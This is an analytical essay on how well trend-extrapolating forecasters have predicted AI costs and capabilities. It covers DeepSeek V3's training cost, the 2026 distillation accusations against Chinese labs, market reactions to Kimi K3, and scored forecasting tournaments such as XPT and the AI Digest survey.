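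However, Ho and colleagues had published a more recent estimate of 2.7-fold a year in 2024, before V3's release. Using that rate in Amodei's calculation gives an expected cost 4.2 to 5.4 times lower than Sonnet's, or $5.6 million to $7.1 million if Sonnet cost $30 million. DeepSeek's $5.576 million is at the bottom of that range, so Amodei did not need to invent a faster rate to make V3 look normal. His choices of Sonnet and the factor of two still benefit from hindsight, so predictions that forecasters recorded before January 2025 are a better test.

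Amodei also had reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement, because he was a competitor and defended export controls. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* critically summarised the export control policy as a choice to live under all-powerful AI owned by Americans instead of by the Chinese.

Amodei's commercial interest is a good reason to distrust his account of Sonnet's cost, but it does not affect the arithmetic. Epoch AI, which was not selling a competing model, similarly concluded from DeepSeek's published details that the cost was plausible, the techniques had developed gradually, and DeepSeek was slightly behind the frontier in efficiency. Amodei also credited DeepSeek with "genuine and impressive innovations" and said the export controls were not the main reason for those innovations.

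### The distillation accusations

Soon after R1's release, the press reported that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training it on outputs from OpenAI's models. Amodei took no position on this. If the suspicion was right, part of V3's or R1's efficiency came from copying more expensive models.

DeepSeek denied part of the accusation in exchanges with reviewers of its R1 paper for *Nature*. It said that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, Scientific American reported, but acknowledged that V3 had learned from web pages, some of which contained AI-generated text. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who reviewed the paper, could not be completely sure that DeepSeek had used no OpenAI examples. But he noted that other labs' attempts to reproduce R1 suggested the method worked well without them. OpenAI also hid o1's full chain of thought from users,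 which made its reasoning harder to copy.

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) made much broader accusations. It said that DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models in violation of the models' terms of use, using networks of intermediaries to avoid detection. It also said that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy, and called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure "misleading" because it left out the true cost of the data obtained this way.

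The agencies' list of models weakens their case about the original V3 and R1. They said DeepSeek had trained the two by distilling 12 American models, but at least eight of those, including Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out after R1. DeepSeek could have used some of the newer models' outputs for the updated versions of V3 and R1 it released during 2025, but not for the originals that unsettled the market that January. It could have used GPT-4 and GPT-4o for the originals, since both were already out and the agencies dated its campaign from at least late 2024.

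Distilled text could have mattered much more in the later stages of training than in pretraining. Even 10 billion distilled tokens would have been less than 0.1% of V3's pretraining data. The later stages use far less text. Epoch AI estimated that the set of examples used for R1's final fine-tuning contained only about 6.4 billion tokens, so a few billion tokens from a stronger model could have made a large difference there.

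Buying those tokens would not have changed V3's cost much. At o1's price of $60 per million, 10 billion tokens would have cost $600,000, about a tenth of the reported total. The cost becomes much larger only if it includes a share of what American companies spent developing the models that produced the tokens, which DeepSeek did not have to pay.

During post-training, DeepSeek also used distillation from one of its own R1-series models to improve V3's reasoning. The published cost has no entry for developing that R1 model. This was legitimate and DeepSeek disclosed it, but it is another reason to treat $5.6 million as the cost of only the final training run.

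China's foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said she had not read the reports, but called on the United States to refrain from unfounded accusations, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). The commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on them, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a neutral and common technique that American companies also used, including on Chinese models.

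That response defends distillation in general more than it answers the charge that particular companies broke terms of use. Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that Chinese organisations were using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways, as reported in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). This evidence makes the agencies' general claim more credible but does not establish what DeepSeek did in 2024.

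If distillation did help V3, it strengthens the case that DeepSeek was not ahead of the trend. Suppose distillation halved the cost. V3 would have cost about $11 million without it. If Sonnet cost $30 million, that is a 2.7-fold saving, which is smaller than even a twofold yearly rate predicts. DeepSeek's own methods would then appear less efficient than the trend. But the forecast that somebody would soon offer similar quality much more cheaply would still be correct, because distillation is one way that happens.

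### DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3 and the markets

DeepSeek continued to sell capable models at low prices. In July 2026, now財經's *AI丨DeepSeek V4「滿血版」將發布* reported that the full release of V4 was imminent. The larger version, V4 Pro, would cost $0.87 per million output tokens off-peak and $1.74 at peak times, compared with $2.20 for R1 a year and a half earlier. A developer who had tried V4 thought its coding was close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But V4 needed more rounds of work than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for the same task, so the gap in price per token overstates the saving on finished work.

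V4 also continued DeepSeek's earlier research. Raschka's *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures* lists a new form of compressed attention among V4's main design changes.

Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights. The model drew comparisons with January 2025. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal article. The three American agencies later accused Moonshot of training K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5.

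K3's reported cost advantage was modest compared with the price trend. The Taiwanese outlet 三立新聞網, in *費半跌落熊市的元兇！揭密中國最強AI模型Kimi K3* (2026), put its cost at 60% of the top American models'. If that means the cost to users, a price falling 13-fold a year would drop by the same 40% in about ten weeks, and one falling 66% a quarter would do so in about six weeks.

Investors nevertheless reacted strongly. An index of chip makers lost about 10% that week, and 三立新聞網 reported that the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index had entered a bear market, usually a fall of at least 20% from its peak. *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026) reported that, according to the market analyst Tony Sycamore, K3 had cut valuation estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic by $314 billion. Shares in the Chinese chip maker SMIC rose by as much as 5.4% the following Monday.

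Some evidence suggests that K3 surprised investors less than DeepSeek did. In early November 2026, Nvidia's shares fell 9.26% in a day, their sharpest one-day decline since the DeepSeek episode, according to *Nvidia stock crashes 9% in worst fall since DeepSeek shock* (Sen, 2026). Any one-day fall in July must therefore have been smaller, at most slightly over half the 17% drop in January 2025.

But share prices are a poor measure of surprise about costs. DeepSeek published V3's training cost a month before Nvidia's shares collapsed, so the cost cannot fully explain the timing. R1 attracted far more public attention, which Amodei suspected was partly because users could read its reasoning. In July 2026, K3 came out on the last trading day of the week, so some of that week's 10% fall probably had other causes.

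Both sell-offs also reflected investors' fear that efficient Chinese models would reduce demand for expensive chips. Amodei called the 2025 fall "baffling" because he expected companies to spend any savings on training better models. American technology shares soon recovered, after OpenAI, Anthropic and others announced investments worth billions of dollars. In 2026, analysts quoted in TechNews 科技新報's *中國 AI 模型嚇壞華爾街* (2026) similarly argued that investors had misunderstood K3 and that it could benefit chip makers. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as V3.

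## How forecasters who extrapolated have fared

Amodei explained DeepSeek's costs after he had seen them, so his calculation does not test whether people who extend the curves are surprised less often than others. A fair test needs forecasts with dates and numbers, made before the outcome by people whose method is known, and forecasts of the same thing made by a different method for comparison. Probabilities also help, because if results keep falling outside ranges that should contain them nine times out of ten, the forecaster has been too confident.

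Several tournaments and surveys have scored forecasts of AI progress, but they recorded what people predicted more carefully than how they arrived at it.

### Forecasts of benchmark scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI models would have achieved on four benchmarks by the end of June in each of the next four years. The forecasters came from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. Their worst error was on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems on which the best model scored 6.9% when the forecasts were commissioned.

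| Date | Forecast made in 2021 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
| June 2025 | 52% | 94.8%, reached by January 2025 |

Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, reported that the first result and the MMLU score, about 68% against a forecast of 57%, were both far out in the tail of the forecasters' probabilities. Progress was somewhat faster than forecast on recognising actions in video, and somewhat slower on classifying images altered to fool a classifier.

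The size of the first MATH error was partly due to chance timing. Google announced Minerva's 50.3% result on the forecast's target date. The best score a day earlier was about 7%, so the same forecast would have been too high then.

Extrapolation would not obviously have helped forecasters here. In the paper that introduced the MATH dataset, accuracy rose very slowly with model size, so extending that trend would have predicted a low score. Minerva scored above the trend through extra training on mathematical text and step-by-step reasoning.

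Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023 in a one-hour exercise with his research group, which he described in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*. The group looked at overall trends, listed specific changes that could raise scores, and guessed how much each would add. He reported in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. He had identified most of the causes of the MATH improvement but forgot that newer models would train on more data.

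Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU again. Their median forecast was 72.5%, and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. Steinhardt had calculated that combining the methods of two existing models would already give 74.2%. Two questions are too few to prove his method better, but he had published his reasoning in advance, so others could check whether it was correct as well as his forecast.

A larger test began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the superforecasters and the experts in the field assigned to what later happened.

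| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. But they did not underestimate technology in general. Both expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper in 2024 than it was, and both greatly overestimated the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would be removing from the air.

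By the end of 2024, forecasters had a longer record to work from, and their benchmark forecasts improved. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored an AI Digest survey in which 421 people predicted results for 2025.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
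| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The FrontierMath forecast was less bold than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 had raised the record to 24% around the time of the survey. The respondents were also far from typical. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and its X account, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

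A few dozen respondents explained their reasoning. On Cybench, where forecasts were furthest off, many had not extended the existing trend, arguing that the test was hard or that companies would avoid publishing high scores that might suggest dangerous abilities. On RE-Bench, those who relied more on past rates of improvement tended to forecast between 0.9 and 1.2, and the result fell in that range.

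Extrapolation did worse on revenue. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents an out-of-date starting figure, but that explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to grow two- to threefold, but it grew 4.8-fold from the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion. Tripling that figure gives only $19.2 billion.

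### Forecasts of spending and efficiency

Forecasters in the XPT also predicted two inputs to AI progress, spending on the largest training run and the efficiency of training. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares their forecasts with historical trends that Epoch AI had extrapolated for its forecasting model.

| Yearly growth in training efficiency | Range |
|---|---|
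| Superforecasters | 1.2x to 1.6x |
| Experts | 1.4x to 1.7x |
| Epoch AI, from past trends | 1.6x to 4.5x |

Hadshar reports that, in their written arguments, teams that forecast above the median extended the existing growth rate, while teams at or below the median assumed a slowdown. OpenAI had measured a 44-fold efficiency gain in image recognition over seven years. One team extended that rate to a 382-fold gain by the end of 2024. Others thought that such growth rarely lasts, or that researchers had lost interest in efficiency.

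Most later estimates for language models are above the superforecasters' whole range. This favours the people who extrapolated but does not settle the XPT question, which was about image classifiers. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* calls it "a bit of a stretch" to apply the XPT answers to the compute that transformative AI will need.

The spending forecasts were easier to check. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the largest experiment by the end of 2024 was $35 million, and the experts' was $60 million. Outside estimates later put GPT-4's training cost at $43 million to $50 million, and OpenAI had trained it before the tournament closed in October 2022. The superforecasters expected spending to grow by an average of only 6% to 11% a year from 2024 to 2050, which could still prove right if spending surges and then stops growing.

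These assumptions greatly affect long-range forecasts. The model's median date for AI that transforms the economy was 2036 with Epoch AI's own inputs, 2052 with the experts' forecasts of spending and efficiency, and 2065 with the superforecasters'.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report shows that a forecast based on trends can still be far too slow. Cotra estimated how much compute human-level AI would need, mainly by comparison with the human brain, and when effective compute would reach that amount. The median date was in the early 2050s.

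*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, written in 2026, finds that Cotra's Bio Anchors report came close in its forecast of spending on compute. The big error was in software progress, which Cotra put at about 30% a year, while Epoch AI's later figures gave about 200%, or threefold growth. Cotra's forecast for effective compute, which combines software progress with growth in compute, was 3.6-fold growth a year, compared with 10.7-fold in the later figures.

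As a simplified example, if human-level AI needed a trillion times more effective compute than was available in 2020, 3.6-fold annual growth would take about 22 years to supply it, and 10.7-fold annual growth would take about 12.

Cotra's main source for software progress was the same image-recognition trend, of about 1.7-fold a year. She adjusted it downward because researchers can improve a narrow benchmark more easily than general ability. Without this adjustment, the 22 years would have been about 18, so the adjustment explains less than half of the ten-year difference. Most of the rest came from using a trend in image recognition, where progress was slower than in language models. Cotra had warned that this was the part of the model she had researched least.

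Some of Cotra's critics did better than she did. Two years later, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research correctly guessed that software would progress faster than her model assumed, and objected that the model treated uncertain growth rates as fixed numbers. Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method and also expected AI sooner than Cotra did. He didn't extrapolate a trend, but reasoned that if the current approach were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find a quicker one first. The quicker approach has not appeared, but his shorter forecast now looks closer than hers.

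### Scenarios and bold dates

In August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, published a detailed story, *What 2026 Looks Like*. He used each year as the starting point for the next, combining trends with a good deal of judgement. In the story, companies in 2024 refine their existing models instead of training much larger ones, and the largest training run uses about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, released that year, used about 4 × 10²⁵. Other developments came sooner than he predicted. In the story, AI matches expert players of the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022.

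Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay assumed that effective compute would grow tenfold a year, close to the 10.7-fold yearly growth in Epoch AI's figures for 2020 to 2025. Most of that period was over when he wrote, so the match mainly shows that he had measured the recent trend well. He also described letting models think for longer as a large gain that had yet to be made, three months before OpenAI announced o1. His central forecast, an improvement by 2027 as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, is not yet due.

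Kokotajlo erred in the other direction in *AI 2027*, a scenario he published with four co-authors in April 2025. In it, AI takes over most AI research during 2027. When the team graded its predictions for 2025, it found that measurable quantities had advanced at very roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. If that ratio held, an event the scenario places in October 2027 would happen in early 2029.

Executives have also predicted too much too soon. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five of the 11 bold public predictions it tracks, and four of those had missed. The misses included Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The site deliberately collects the boldest claims, so the 20% success rate does not describe forecasters in general.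 Still, Amodei's early work on scaling laws did not make his dates reliable.

### Predictions of stagnation

Predictions that progress will stall seldom include a date and a number. In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. Minerva's jump on MATH came three months later and GPT-4 a year later, but the essay had not specified a result that would prove it wrong.

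The XPT's written arguments are easier to grade. One team said that training costs had been stuck at around $10 million for several years. Another argued that a shortage of text would keep models small, and that GPT-4 "will likely not be significantly larger than Chinchilla". OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's size, but outsiders estimate that it used more than 30 times as much training compute as Chinchilla. The data shortage did constrain the choice of model size, but the team mistakenly treated it as a limit on spending.

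Sceptics have had better results over shorter periods. Marcus predicted that 2024 would end with seven to ten models at GPT-4's level, no massive advance and a price war. Many companies did match GPT-4 that year, prices fell and GPT-5 did not appear. Reports of a scaling wall that November also described real disappointment with larger pretraining runs. But o1's large gains in mathematics two months earlier are hard to reconcile with his prediction of no massive advance.

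In November 2026 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued that capabilities would keep improving quickly but that AI would affect society slowly, because people and organisations take time to change. The 2025 survey offers mixed evidence on this. Revenue grew much faster than even enthusiasts expected, but only about 0.6% of Americans named technology as the country's most important problem, against a forecast of 2%.

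### Choosing which trend to extend

In its later survey, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025), the Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions more than 300 experts and about 60 superforecasters. In April and May 2026 it asked them to forecast the longest time horizon at 80% reliability that METR would report by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

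The experts' median of 3.4 hours is exactly what the old seven-month doubling time implies. The faster four-month rate would have given about 6.4 hours. Respondents may have reached their estimates some other way, but an extrapolator could be badly surprised just by choosing the longer record.

The panel's longer forecast departed from both trends. The median expert gave even odds that AI would manage eight-hour tasks at 80% reliability by 2030. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030 implies a doubling time of more than two years. The experts therefore expected progress to roughly follow the trend for eight months and then slow sharply.

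Extrapolation has so far worked well for predicting AI's own forecasting skill. Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that people who extrapolate trends had long predicted that AI would beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled humans on its benchmark (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). Parity is slightly less than what was predicted, but the prediction still has a year to run.

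*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the scores of a team of AI systems in contests against professional forecasters, where zero means a tie. The score fell from −8.9 in late 2024 to −17.7 and then −20.0 in the first half of 2025. Anyone who extrapolated from those scores would have expected AI to fall further behind. But by summer 2026 the score was −0.26, too close to zero to show that the professionals were better.

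### The Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that forecasters on Metaculus had expected a proof in about 2035, and as recently as July in the 2040s. Some of those forecasts were probably out of date, because users do not keep revising their answers, but few people expected a proof in 2026.

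LEAP had asked about these problems in August and September 2025. The median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve one or substantially help solve one by 2030. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), people who gave high probabilities cited the rapid rise in scores on FrontierMath and at the Mathematical Olympiad. Those who gave low probabilities pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, and said that the rest needed creativity that current systems lacked.

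The trend in benchmark scores was a better basis for forecasting here than the past rate of solutions, which reflected what people could do without AI. But forecasters could not use the scores to predict a date, because nobody knew what score corresponded to proving the Riemann hypothesis.

The experts' 10% for 2027 was too high for a different reason. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts the solution, at least two years after publication. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster interviewed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, noticed this rule and gave 2% for 2027. For 2030 he gave 40%, twice the panel's median. He was influenced most by a statement from the head of Google DeepMind that a solution might be a year and a half away, so he got closer than the panel largely by judging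 how much to trust an insider.

### Who expected cheaper models

Testing whether extrapolators expected a model like DeepSeek's V3 requires a rate of cost decline stated before V3 appeared in December 2024, which benchmark forecasts do not provide. Several such rates existed for training costs, and the table uses each in Amodei's calculation, again assuming that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $30 million.

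| Source of the rate | Yearly fall | Expected cost of V3 |
|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 1.2x to 1.6x | $9.5 million to $12.8 million |
| Image-recognition trend, published in 2020 | 1.7x | $8.7 million to $10.0 million |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.7x | $5.6 million to $7.1 million |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | 3.2x | $4.7 million to $6.3 million |

DeepSeek reported a cost of $5.576 million. Anyone using either of the 2024 rates would have expected roughly that, while the superforecasters' rates imply a cost about twice as high. But extending the best-known efficiency trend of 2020 would have given an estimate nearly as far off. The advantage came more from using recent measurements of language models than from extrapolating.

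This is still a weak test, because it relies on a guess at Sonnet's cost and on choices Amodei made in hindsight. Ho and colleagues measured a past rate and did not forecast V3. Aschenbrenner projected his rate forward, but he used it to predict more capable models rather than a cheap competitor.

The prices customers pay also followed a trend that could be forecast. In November 2024 Guido Appenzeller, of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, estimated that the price of a given level of performance was falling tenfold a year. At that rate a price drops only about 2.2-fold in four months, so the 27-fold gap between o1's price and R1's should also have surprised people who followed this trend. Marcus had expected a price war because he thought no company had a lasting advantage. His prediction came closer to what happened with R1 than any efficiency curve did.

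### Extrapolation compared with expert judgement

Successful forecasts attract attention, and with enough forecasters, some will be right by luck. People who expected AI all along can also remember their views as more precise than they were. Steinhardt's contest, the XPT and the AI Digest survey avoid much of these problems because they scored everyone who took part.

No camp is consistently right in those records. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than people who expected it later, but were no more accurate overall. In the XPT, accuracy on short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with views about long-term risk. Forecasters have not always been too cautious, either. A 2021 analysis cited by Open Philanthropy examined 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus and found weak, inconclusive evidence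 that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred.

The XPT also compared people's forecasts with two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. On average, individual experts and superforecasters beat neither rule. The medians of their forecasts were much more accurate, and there was weak evidence that they beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule.

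That result covers all 38 questions resolved so far, including ones on nuclear weapons, bioweapons and energy. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The result therefore supports starting from a trend and departing from it only for good reasons. It does not show how well the trend rule would have done on AI alone, where MATH scores went from 7% to 50% in a day.
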